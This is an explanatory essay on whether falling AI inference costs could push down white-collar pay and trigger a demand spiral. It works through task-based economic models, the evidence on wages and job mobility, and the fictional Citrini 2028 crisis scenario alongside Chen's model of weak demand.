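# Could falling AI inference costs depress white-collar wages faster than markets can adjust?

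## What inference, labour demand and market adjustment mean

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer or carry out a task. It is quickly getting cheaper, and the models can do a growing share of office work. Economists, investors and central bankers disagree about how this will affect office workers and those who sell to them. In the most pessimistic view, white-collar pay falls, spending falls as a result, and the economy enters a slump before it can adjust.

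That view strings together five claims:

1. AI work gets cheaper for the firms that buy it.
2. Pay falls in the occupations whose tasks AI can do.
3. The people who earn less also spend less, and nobody else makes up the difference.
4. Firms lose sales, and prices and profits respond in ways that lead to further cuts.
5. All this happens faster than workers, firms and governments can adjust.

Any of these steps can happen without the next. The price of inference could collapse without changing a profession's pay, because its members use the new tools to sell more work. Pay could fall without much effect on total spending, if customers spend elsewhere what they save on cheaper services. Total spending could dip, and a central bank could raise it again by cutting interest rates. If the whole sequence took thirty years, it would be more a slow change in who earns what than a crisis.

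### What a firm buys when it buys inference

A developer trains a model on huge amounts of data, and customers then run it repeatedly. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, defines training as the stage in which a model learns and inference as the stage in which it applies what it has learned. For an employer comparing a model with a member of staff, inference is the relevant cost because it recurs with each piece of work, as a wage does.

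Developers often charge for inference by the token, a small chunk of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English a token is about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 3,000-word market report is about 4,000 tokens long. The customer also pays for the material the model reads and, in models that work through a problem before answering, for hidden "reasoning" tokens, which the developer bills as output. Two models can split the same text differently and reason at different lengths, so the one with the lower price per token may cost more for a given job.

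Employers care about the cost per finished task, which includes tokens, human checking and the repair of failures. Market research analysts in the United States had a median wage of $37.87 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *Market Research Analysts and Marketing Specialists*, a page in the US Labor Department's database of occupations. If a model drafts a report using $2 of tokens (an invented figure) and an analyst spends half an hour checking it, the draft costs about $21. Halving the token price would reduce that to about $20.

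Producing tokens requires compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity that run the models. When firms want more inference than the available compute can supply, its price can stop falling, or rise.

### White-collar work and exposed occupations

White-collar work has no precise boundary. The OECD's statistical glossary, reproduced in Designing Buildings' *White-collar workers*, includes office, clerical, administrative, sales, professional and technical employees, and excludes production and maintenance workers. In the United States, the matching groups made up about 62 per cent of employment in 2024, or roughly 100 million people, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tables. That count includes nurses, schoolteachers and supermarket cashiers, whom people rarely have in mind when they worry about cheap inference.

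Researchers prefer a different measure, exposure, which they calculate task by task. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) ask whether access to a current AI system could cut the time a task takes by at least half, at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system could save that much time on its own, one half if it would need extra software, deeper links into the firm's own systems or an understanding of images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

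Suppose an analyst spends 40 per cent of the week writing and summarising (score 1), 30 per cent working on data locked inside the client's systems (score 0.5) and 30 per cent in meetings and directing interviewers (score 0). The job's exposure is the time-weighted average of these scores, 0.55. The score of 0.5 is a convention, and Mouchel and colleagues stress that no data can settle what it should be. Changing it to 0 would lower the job's exposure to 0.40, and changing it to 1 would raise it to 0.70.

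People may not use AI for every task it could do. For instance, a model could in theory speed up authorising drug refills, but researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had not observed Claude doing it. They count a task only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, and they give full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which the model assists a person. An occupation can therefore be called exposed either because AI can do a large share of its tasks or because people already use AI for them.

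An analyst in a highly exposed job may lose that job, or may produce twice as many reports and earn more, so exposure is not a forecast of layoffs or pay.

### An office job as a bundle of tasks

Dividing the job into tasks helps show what separates those two outcomes. O*NET OnLine lists thirteen tasks for market research analysts, including gathering data on competitors' prices, devising surveys, forecasting sales, writing up findings, directing interviewers and advising managers in meetings. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat all production as a range of tasks that either labour or capital (machines and software) can perform. A firm uses capital for a task when capital can do it and costs less than labour.

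The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when AI takes over tasks that people used to do. If a research agency used AI to produce competitor tables and first drafts, for example, it would need fewer analyst hours for its existing work. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when lower costs lead to more business. The agency could sell its reports for less, so more clients would order them, and each report would still need someone to devise the survey and talk to the client.

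Sales growth depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If a 10 per cent price cut raises orders by 20 per cent, the elasticity is about 2 and the agency's revenue grows. If it raises orders by only 3 per cent, the elasticity is about 0.3 and the agency does much the same work with fewer people.

New-task creation is the appearance of new kinds of work for people. For example, an agency might start to need staff who audit AI-written survey summaries or design studies that were once too expensive to run. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement because it brings labour back into production.

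They tie the three effects together with one identity:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is the income that production generates, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. In a task-based model of automation, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered from those where people have the least advantage over machines to those where they have the most. Capital performs every task up to a point I, and in the simplest case the labour share is N − I. The share falls when automation raises I and rises when new tasks raise N.

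This example uses invented numbers and treats the agency and its AI supplier as one business. At first, N = 1 and I = 0.4, so workers receive 60 per cent of $10 million in value added, or $6 million. Automation then raises I to 0.5, which cuts the workers' share to 50 per cent. If value added grows to $11 million, the wage bill falls to $5.5 million. Value added would have to reach $12 million to bring the wage bill back to $6 million. New tasks that raise N to 1.06 would raise the wage bill to $6.16 million, even with value added at $11 million.

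In this framework, automation by itself always lowers the labour share, but it lowers the wage bill only when the productivity effect is too small to offset that fall. The productivity effect is proportional to the cost saving, so the technologies that most threaten labour demand are those only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies".

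Cheaper inference therefore has two opposing effects on labour demand. It shifts more tasks from people to machines, which displaces labour. In tasks that machines already do, it only makes the output cheaper, which in the model raises demand for labour. Which effect is larger depends on how many tasks are close to switching from people to machines.

A smaller wage bill can mean fewer jobs, lower pay or both. The split depends on how readily people leave an occupation when its pay falls and on how freely pay can change, so it cannot be worked out from the identity alone.

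### How wages come back as revenue

The agency's wages also matter to firms outside market research. Analysts spend their pay on rent, groceries and holidays, and those sellers use the revenue to pay their own workers, suppliers and owners, who spend in turn. Household consumption is one part of aggregate demand, the total spending in an economy by households, firms, government and foreign buyers.

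If the agency replaces an analyst earning $80,000 a year with AI that does the same work for $20,000, the AI supplier receives the $20,000, and the other $60,000 goes to the agency's owners as profit or to its clients as lower prices. If this happens across a country and the gains go to owners, the labour share falls.

It affects spending because people differ in their marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar of income that they spend. The models in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) and *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) both give workers a higher propensity than owners of capital. If the analyst would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend 40, consumption falls by $40,000 in the first round. A new job or unemployment benefit for the analyst would make that fall smaller.

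The agency will lose almost no sales, because its former analyst never bought market reports. Landlords, grocers and airlines will lose sales instead. Economists call this a demand externality, meaning a loss of sales that one firm's layoffs impose on other firms and that the firm ignores when deciding whether to lay people off.

The new recipients save whatever they do not consume, and their savings can pay for investment, including in data centres. Interest rates help to match saving and investment, because cheaper borrowing encourages firms to invest and households to spend. The natural interest rate is the rate, after inflation, at which the economy would be at full employment. It falls when consumption weakens and investment does not rise enough to make up the difference. A central bank can usually lower its own rate in response, but it may be unable to cut far enough if that rate is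 already about zero.

Money wages also tend to change slowly, and employers seldom cut them. This is called nominal wage rigidity. An employer who cannot easily reduce an analyst's salary may freeze it while prices rise, which lowers the real wage (what the salary buys). The employer may instead offer the next recruit less, or hire nobody. A drop in demand for analysts can therefore appear in vacancies and unemployment before it appears in pay.

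### Four things "adjustment" can mean

People who argue about whether markets can adjust in time often mean different things by "adjust". In the narrowest sense, markets adjust when wages and prices move. If firms want fewer analysts, analysts' pay falls until firms find it worth hiring them again. The fall in wages is then itself the adjustment, so asking whether AI could depress wages faster than markets adjust is close to a contradiction.

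Adjustment can also mean that workers retrain, move for work, or switch to occupations in which AI does less. In a speech reported in Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a gradual scenario of this kind. Unemployment might rise somewhat while workers' skills don't match vacancies, but students would choose different training, and many workers would retrain and keep their jobs or find new ones.

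Others use "adjustment" to mean that firms invest and create new work, which is new-task creation again. For this to happen, someone has to discover what customers will pay people to do. A fall in analysts' pay may encourage that discovery but cannot produce it by itself. The word can also refer to policy, as when central banks change interest rates or governments pay benefits, cut taxes on labour or fund training.

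The coherent version of the worry is that pay in exposed occupations, or hiring where pay is rigid, falls before job changes, new work and policy can catch up. Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, called the result "technological unemployment", which arises when economies in the use of labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He thought it a passing phase. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that displaced workers are also customers, so their lost spending hurts firms in the meantime, even if new work eventually arrives.

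There are four positions on this worry. Citrini Research offers *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) as a scenario, not a prediction. It describes a spiral in which layoffs cut spending and weakened firms respond by buying more AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms will automate more than is good even for their own owners, because each firm bears only a fraction of the lost demand it causes. Others expect markets to absorb the shock. They argue that production creates income for somebody and that scarce compute limits how fast firms can automate. This group includes Citadel Securities, a trading firm whose rebuttal of the Citrini essay was reported in *Fortune* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Fornaro and Wolf argue that central banks and governments may determine whether the same technology leads to a slump or a boom.

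## Why cheap AI could pull down pay in exposed occupations

Pay in an exposed occupation can fall even if the economy never slumps. The argument is that a firm will not pay a person more for a task than it costs to have AI finish it. If a model and a quick check can produce an acceptable table of competitors' prices for $5, an analyst must make the table by hand for $5 or do something else. Each drop in AI's cost per finished task lowers this ceiling on pay, regardless of the analyst's training.

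The ceiling applies to individual tasks, but employers pay for whole jobs. An analyst's pay also depends on which tasks are left for people and how many other people can do them.

### One report, with and without AI

Suppose, with invented figures, that a market report takes an analyst 10 hours at $60 an hour and costs $600. With AI, it takes $20 of inference and 3 hours of human checking and repair at the same rate, for a total of $200. An analyst working without AI could then charge at most $200 for the report, or $20 an hour. For the seven hours of work that AI replaced, a person could charge at most $20, which is less than $3 an hour.

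AI cannot do the other three hours of work, so its cost does not limit what analysts can charge for them. A client who used to pay $600 might keep paying that, which would leave $580 for three hours of checking, or about $193 an hour. Analysts could get that much only if very few people were able to do the checking. If many can, agencies will undercut one another until the total price is close to $200.

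Each report then needs 70 per cent less labour, and the agency must sell many more of them to keep its analysts busy. If the elasticity of demand is a constant e, cutting the price to a third multiplies orders by 3 to the power e. At the old wage, total hours hold up only if

3^e × 3 hours ≥ 10 hours

so 3^e must reach 10/3, which requires an elasticity of about 1.1. If inference then falls from $20 to $2, the report costs $182 and the required elasticity drops to about 1.0. The table starts from 100 reports and 1,000 hours of work, and adds a case in which a better model cuts the checking to one hour.

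| Inference and human time per report | Price | Elasticity needed to keep 1,000 hours | Hours if elasticity is 0.5 | Hours if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 and 3 hours | $200 | 1.10 | 520 | 1,559 |
| $2 and 3 hours | $182 | 1.01 | 545 | 1,796 |
| $20 and 1 hour | $80 | 1.14 | 274 | 2,054 |

Cheaper tokens alone slightly help the remaining workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 90 per cent fall in the inference bill adds 25 hours. But the better model nearly halves the hours, and it helps analysts as a group only if clients respond strongly to the lower price.

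A forecast that AI will become ten times cheaper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these changes it refers to. The changes are linked in practice, because when tokens are cheap, a firm can have a model check its own work or take over more tasks. But the threat to analysts comes from the drop in the hours of human work needed.

Optimists often call the right-hand column the Jevons effect, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. Here the analysts' hours correspond to the coal. The effect is plausible at first for market reports, because a small firm that would never have spent $600 may well spend $200. It is less plausible for work such as statutory audits, because a company needs one a year at any price. Demand can also become less elastic as prices fall, because clients have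 limited time to read reports. If the agency can keep charging $600, orders don't rise and hours fall by 70 per cent.

When orders grow too slowly to keep all 1,000 hours of work, there is downward pressure on pay. To keep those hours, the analysts' hourly wage would have to fall from $60 to about $46 with an elasticity of 0.9, or to about $11 with an elasticity of 0.5. Hardly any analysts would stay for $11 an hour, so most of the adjustment would then come from people leaving.

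### If AI can do the remaining hours too

The three hours of checking protect analysts only while AI can't do that work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out where wages end up if AI eventually can. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that compute grows without limit, markets are competitive, and doubling all inputs doubles output.

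Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can leave at a fixed amount while it grows. Energy production and logistics are among his possible bottlenecks, while hospitality and customer support may be supplementary. In the long run, firms automate all the bottlenecks. A worker who competes with AI then earns

wage = A × compute-equivalent units

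where A is the value of what one more unit of compute can produce, and the compute-equivalent units are the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work that person can do. If replicating an hour of an analyst's hardest work takes 600 units, and each unit could produce 10 cents of output elsewhere, the analyst earns $60 an hour. If a better algorithm needs only 300 units, and A stays the same, the wage falls to $30. People in supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than their own compute cost, because otherwise firms would automate it. Comparative advantage may leave people plenty of work in such an economy, but it doesn't lift their pay above this cap.

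In Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, even though labour's share of income goes to zero. The share falls because compute keeps growing while the value of human work stays bounded. To prove that total wages don't fall, Restrepo imagines a small, representative group of workers who withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. They could still earn their old wages there, so a competitive economy that uses them efficiently must pay the group at least that much. The proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI firms for land, energy or other scarce inputs. It also covers workers only as a group, so analysts can lose while others gain.

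Much depends on the premise that AI can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models an economy in which essential physical tasks need far more compute than mental ones. If compute is bounded, or if no amount of it can replicate some physical tasks, people can keep doing those tasks and labour keeps a positive share of income. That would help electricians more than market analysts, whose mental work takes less compute to automate.

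In Restrepo's account of the transition, firms automate gradually when compute is scarce, and pay for each skill moves smoothly, with temporary declines while people shift to other tasks. When compute is plentiful but firms lack a capable algorithm, they adopt each new capability as soon as it arrives, and wages can change suddenly. In this second case, automating the last task that a group of workers can do always makes their pay drop, because it had included a premium for being the only ones who could do that task. A sudden fall in white-collar pay is therefore more likely to follow a jump in AI capability than a steady decline in token prices.

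### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages can collapse before AI can do every task, and even if it never can. The paper ranks tasks by how much compute a machine needs to perform them. Either capital or labour can do the tasks below a moving threshold, while only labour can do those above it. The tasks complement one another, so more spreadsheets can't easily make up for missing judgement.

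With a fixed stock of capital, automation first raises wages, because machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. As it continues, the same number of people crowd into fewer and fewer human-only tasks, and wages fall. Labour stays scarcer than capital only while

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is capital, L is labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With equal amounts of capital and labour, scarcity ends when machines can do half the tasks. With ten times as much capital, it lasts until they can do ten-elevenths, or about 91 per cent. In a version of this second case where tasks are strong complements, wages climb until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks and then plunge by about 85 per cent. Rising pay in the early years of AI is therefore weak evidence about the later ones.

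Investment counteracts the fall in wages, because building more data centres, machines and factories makes labour scarcer relative to capital. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks by 1 per cent a year and wages grow roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent. With their parameter values, their formula implies that faster automation raises long-run wage growth until that share is shrinking by 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, further acceleration slows wage growth. Above 18 per cent, wages fall to the level of the return on capital and stay there. These thresholds come from an illustrative calibration and are not estimates for the real economy.

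The scenario closest to the worry about office work is a "bout of automation", in which AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse within the first few years, bottoming out at about 64 per cent below their starting level. Around year nine, enough capital has accumulated for labour to become scarce again, and wages recover. If AI instead takes over every task within five years, wages collapse permanently after about three years.

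This model has no unemployment and no shortfall in spending. A single representative household owns all the capital and supplies all the labour, so output keeps growing while wages collapse. New jobs can do little to support wages in the model, because Korinek and Suh treat them as new combinations of small, unchanging tasks that machines may already be able to do. Wages do worse if production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as minerals. If that input receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even at the business-as-usual pace of automation.

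### Why workers might gain on average

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, argue that such gloom usually depends on assumptions that its proponents haven't spelled out. In the simplest version of their model, the economy makes one good with one type of labour, and

total wages = output − materials − (interest rate + depreciation) × capital

Better technology raises output. If the interest rate stays constant, competition keeps the return on each machine unchanged, and extra machines earn only what they add to production. The gain goes to workers because labour is the one input the economy can't produce more of.

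With many goods and many types of worker, they find that better technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machines and computers, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. At least one type of worker must gain either way. *Robot arithmetic* (2019), the published version, says more cautiously that new technology is "unlikely" to lower wages for all workers. If people can move between occupations so easily that relative pay never changes, workers of every type gain.

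These results require constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a constant interest rate. They can fail if technology lets firms raise their mark-ups, or if the gains go to some other scarce input, such as a rare earth used to build robots. They also fail if machines become perfect substitutes for people, because labour is then no longer scarce.

The result depends heavily on the interest-rate assumption, which means that firms can get capital as fast as they want it. Korinek and Suh's most favourable case for wages makes the same assumption, and wages there also rise with automation until machines can do the last task. The two models therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. According to slides on Caselli and Manning's result in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, if a rising return on capital lowers wages, workers are suffering from too little investment.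 A prolonged shortage of AI chips would lower wages in this way, although it would also slow automation.

Caselli and Manning's results are much less reassuring for people in exposed occupations than for workers in general. Their main result concerns the average wage, and they accept that a majority of workers could lose. They also compare economies that have finished adjusting, so their results don't cover the years of adjustment. Pay for market analysts, for example, could halve and the paper's results could still hold.

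### Whether AI removes the expert part of the job

Pay for the analyst's remaining three hours of work depends on who else can do it. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. In this theory, if technology removes the routine part of a job, fewer people qualify for the expert work that remains, and pay rises. Removing the expert part lets many more people qualify, so pay falls even though each worker produces more.

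Their main example compares two clerical jobs that both looked ripe for computerisation in 1980. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. It took over pricing and record-keeping from inventory clerks and left them the counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson report these changes, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
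|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers could do a similar number of the tasks in the jobs of accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but pay moved in opposite directions. Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent while their number fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 per cent while their number nearly tripled.

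Two occupations can't establish a rule, and both have other possible explanations. The boom in warehouse work from online shopping would have added inventory jobs anyway. Accounting clerks may have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this second possibility, but their model excludes it by assuming that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output is above 1. That cutoff is close to the threshold in the report example, so the model leaves out one of the main ways office workers could lose.

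Their stronger evidence comes from 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They scored the expertise in each task by how specialised the words in its official description were, then compared the tasks that occupations had lost, kept and gained. *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), their essay applying the theory to AI, reports that wages rose by 18 per cent when an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, a measure of spread. Occupations whose requirements rose also tended to lose jobs relative to others. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

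In their essay, Autor and Thompson suggest that AI could affect senior and junior members of the same profession differently. Writing standard code is a routine chore for a senior programmer, and handing it to AI leaves more time for design, but writing working code is the expert part of a junior programmer's job. They expect entry-level pay to fall, though employment might rise as people without deep technical skills enter the field. They expect a similar pattern in medicine if AI takes over difficult diagnoses and regulators let nurse practitioners use it, in which case doctors' pay could fall while nurse practitioners' pay rises.

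The effect on the market analyst's pay depends heavily on how much expertise it takes to check the AI's work. Experienced analysts become more valuable if spotting a plausible but false sales forecast takes ten years in the industry, but the agency will hire recent graduates if they can do it with a checklist. A more capable model could lead the agency to switch from experienced analysts to graduates, because errors that only an expert would notice might become rare enough for clients to tolerate.

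### Weaker bargaining power while the jobs remain

AI can also hold down pay without replacing anyone. Employees can push for a pay rise when they can credibly threaten to leave, but that threat weakens if AI reduces openings at other firms. Meanwhile, AI gives employers better alternatives. An agency that could switch to the $200 method has more bargaining power over pay even if it never switches.

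Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, find signs of the first mechanism in US data on knowledge-intensive industries such as finance and professional services. They compared occupations with high and low exposure before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with a fall of 2.8 percentage points in the yearly rate of direct moves between jobs, or 29 per cent of the earlier average. They found no significant change in the rate at which people left for lasting non-employment. They also found lower pay in exposed jobs.

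People moved less, and quits in highly exposed jobs also became less sensitive to the wages firms posted, while the change was small in less exposed jobs. This fits the bargaining explanation better than the possibility that people were happier where they were, because an employer who loses fewer people by paying less has less reason to pay more.

Across the study's whole sample, 1 per cent lower pay went with about 2.3 per cent more departures. Labour economists often double this figure to estimate how strongly a firm's workforce responds to its pay, which gives about 4.5. In the standard model of employer power, a worker then earns 4.5/5.5, or about 82 per cent, of what they add to the firm's revenue. If 1 per cent lower pay led to only 1.5 per cent more departures (an invented figure), that share would fall to 75 per cent. Pay would drop by roughly 8 per cent with no change in productivity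 and no layoffs.

### Crowding into other occupations

People who lose office jobs, or never get one, look for work elsewhere, which can lower pay in occupations that AI has barely affected. Quartz reports Autor's account that many telephone operators and typists moved into service jobs, where they put downward pressure on wages that were already low.

Suppose 100,000 former office workers enter an occupation that employs a million people. If employers there hire 2 per cent more people for each 1 per cent fall in pay, pay must fall by about 5 per cent to create work for all the newcomers. The fall is smaller if demand for the occupation's services is already growing, and larger if employers have little use for extra staff.

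In Autor and Thompson's model, wage pressure spreads from more expert jobs to less expert ones, because experts can do less expert work but not the reverse. They cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which workers displaced from routine jobs mainly pushed down the pay of less-educated workers. An analyst who loses their job can apply fairly quickly to be an office manager or a shop supervisor, but becoming a nurse or an electrician takes years of training and usually a licence. Displaced workers are therefore likely to crowd most into jobs that are easy to enter, which are often poorly paid already.

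Crowding also changes how to read Caselli and Manning's result on mobility. When workers can switch occupations easily, pay in the exposed occupation falls less because some of them leave, but their move lowers pay in the occupations they enter. A comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations could then show only a small gap even if AI had reduced pay in both.

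## The argument that lost pay feeds a spiral of falling spending

Lower pay for analysts harms the wider economy only if their lost spending leads other firms to cut jobs and pay too. In February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah described such a spiral in a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028 that looks back on a crisis. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, the S&P 500 has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56 to 46 per cent in four years.

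They presented it as a way to explore a neglected risk and wrote that parts of it would certainly not happen, but it still alarmed investors. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) linked it to a sell-off and reported Shah's call for a tax on windfall gains from AI. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* reports that 16 million people read the essay on X, and that shares in IBM fell nearly 13 per cent and those in the investment firm KKR 9 per cent. Share prices fall for many reasons, so these drops are weak evidence of whether the scenario is sound.

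### The loop, step by step

1. AI improves, and firms find that they can do the same work with fewer office staff.
2. They cut staff, and at first their profits rise.
3. People who lose their jobs, or take worse ones, spend less.
4. Firms that sell to them lose revenue, and protect their profit margins by buying more AI and cutting more staff.

AI keeps getting better and cheaper, and the loop starts again. In the scenario, the software company ServiceNow charges clients for each user, so clients that cut 15 per cent of their staff also cancel 15 per cent of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off 15 per cent of its workforce and spends the savings on AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 at another software company ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and drivers' pay falls as many others like her do the same.

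A loop like this can also die out. Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar of payroll cuts reduces sales enough to cause another 40 cents of cuts elsewhere. The next round would be 16 cents, and all the cuts, including the first dollar, would add up to about $1.67. The total would grow without limit only if each round were at least as large as the one before. Citrini Research doesn't estimate this ratio but argues that the loop has "no natural brake".

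### Why falling sales might not stop firms buying AI

In an ordinary downturn, firms with falling sales stop investing. Interest rates fall, firms run down their stocks of unsold goods, and eventually they start buying again. Citrini Research argues that AI is different because firms buy it as a running cost in place of payroll. Its example is a company that cuts annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, which lowers the total from $105 million to $90 million. Weak demand therefore need not reduce sales of AI.

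The arithmetic is right, but some things would still slow the spiral. Each round of cuts leaves less payroll to replace. A company that loses customers also needs less AI, because it has fewer invoices to process and fewer reports to write. Further cuts also require AI that can do tasks the previous models couldn't, and the scenario simply assumes that such models keep arriving.

A deeper problem with the fourth step of the loop is that a profit-seeking firm replaces staff with AI whenever that is cheaper, whether its sales are rising or falling. Falling sales speed up the process only if the firm had been putting off savings it could already have made. Firms may well do that, since reorganisation is disruptive and managers may avoid it until they have no choice. But a slump would then mostly bring forward cuts that were coming anyway, and its effect on automation would fade once firms had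 caught up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument about competing firms doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't rely on falling sales to trigger automation.

### "Ghost GDP" and who receives the money

In the scenario, commentators use "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". A cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan, but it doesn't spend money on meals or holidays as workers do.

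Taken literally, this can't last. Firms stop producing output that nobody buys, and if somebody does buy it, the money becomes someone's income. Income from chips goes to their owners, who can spend it. When the company in the example cuts its payroll by $30 million, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the other $15 million to its owners or customers.

A coherent version of the argument assumes that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, and it holds only if investment doesn't make up for the lost consumer spending. Even in the scenario, the largest data-centre companies are still spending $150–200 billion a quarter, though some of that money goes to chipmakers in Taiwan and Korea while American shops lose customers.

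Much of the scenario involves AI agents eliminating middlemen's fees, which also raises the question of who receives the money. In one example, the commission for a home buyer's agent falls from 2.5–3 per cent to under 1 per cent. On a $500,000 home, the buyer or seller keeps at least $7,500 that used to go to the agent. Citrini Research traces how the agent's lost income affects the economy but doesn't do the same for the money the customer keeps.

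Chen (2026) models much the same story in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. Chen defines Ghost GDP as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total labour income. Because labour income is output multiplied by the labour share, Ghost GDP is the rate at which the labour share falls. In the 2028 scenario, it would be about 5 per cent a year.

How much this reduces consumption depends on how much workers and owners of capital each spend from extra income. Chen assumes that workers spend 85 cents of an extra dollar and owners of capital spend 15 cents. On that assumption, a fall in the labour share from 56 to 46 per cent lowers consumption from about 54 to 47 per cent of output. Output would have to grow by about 15 per cent over the same period to keep total consumption from falling.

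Chen's equation produces the 15 cents by requiring the two figures to add up to a dollar. Chen notes that empirical estimates for capital income are higher, at 30 to 40 cents. At 35 cents, output growth of about 9 per cent would be enough, or just over 2 per cent a year for four years. Somebody would still have to buy the extra output, so investment, government purchases or exports would need to grow faster than consumption.

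Chen also argues that a falling labour share slows the circulation of money, and points out that US money velocity (GDP divided by the money stock) fell by 36 per cent between 1997 and 2025. But Chen's formula makes velocity proportional to consumption and leaves out investment, although buying a data centre also moves money. Even putting the whole 19 per cent fall in the labour share since 1960 into the formula lowers velocity by only about 15 per cent, so most of the 36 per cent fall must have other causes.

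### Savings, private credit and mortgages

Well-paid workers usually have savings. In the scenario, those who lose their jobs draw on their savings to keep spending normally for two or three quarters, so official figures look healthy until the damage is well advanced. People who still have jobs then start saving more because they fear they are next.

Caution among people who still have jobs matters a great deal to the result. In Citrini Research's account, a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent, and white-collar workers do about 75 per cent of that spending. If 2 per cent of those workers, with average spending for the group, stopped all discretionary purchases, total discretionary spending would directly fall by only 1.5 per cent. The rest of the fall must come from layoffs among unusually high earners, or from cutbacks by people who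 haven't lost their jobs.

Debt then makes the slump worse. Many private credit loans, which are made by investment funds instead of banks, financed buyouts of software companies. Lenders assumed that subscription revenue would keep coming in. In the scenario, it doesn't, and in 2027 the customer-service software company Zendesk breaches the terms of a $5 billion loan. Fund managers had said they could wait out such losses because investors couldn't withdraw their money. But some of that money belongs to life insurers that the fund managers own, and it backs households' annuities. Regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against the loans, which forces them to raise money or sell assets in a falling market.

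The mortgage market is larger, at about $13 trillion. Lenders assume that a borrower's income will last for as long as 30 years. The borrowers in the scenario have excellent credit records and made 20 per cent down payments, so the loans were sound when the banks made them. By June 2028, house prices have fallen 11 per cent in San Francisco and 9 per cent in Seattle, and early missed payments are rising in areas with many technology and finance workers. The scenario does not reach a full mortgage crisis.

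Chen models the risk with a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments and has a volatility of 20 per cent. The borrower defaults if income falls below those payments. The figures for losses of 20 and 30 per cent are Chen's, and the same formula gives the figure for 10 per cent.

| Permanent loss of income | Income divided by debt payments | Chance of default in a year |
|---|---|---|
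| None | 1.50 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1.35 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 1.20 | 18.1% |
| 30% | 1.05 | 40.3% |

Each further loss of income raises the risk of default more than the last, so a large pay cut for a few borrowers can cause more defaults than a small cut for many. The formula overstates the risk for homeowners, who can draw on savings or sell a house worth more than the mortgage.

Chen accepts that a national crisis would also require the losses to be lasting and to hit many borrowers at once, and lenders to be unable or unwilling to renegotiate. Severe local housing slumps don't necessarily spread, and Chen cites Detroit, where house prices fell 40 per cent when the car industry collapsed in the 2000s, and Houston, where they fell 30 per cent in the 1980s oil bust. Chen also points out that private credit was fragile before AI, and that higher interest rates could trigger the same losses.

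Lower prices for services could limit the fall in spending, because a given wage would buy more. But fixed mortgage payments would not shrink. Chen's stress test assumes that pay falls faster than prices.

### Chen's equations and a faulty proof

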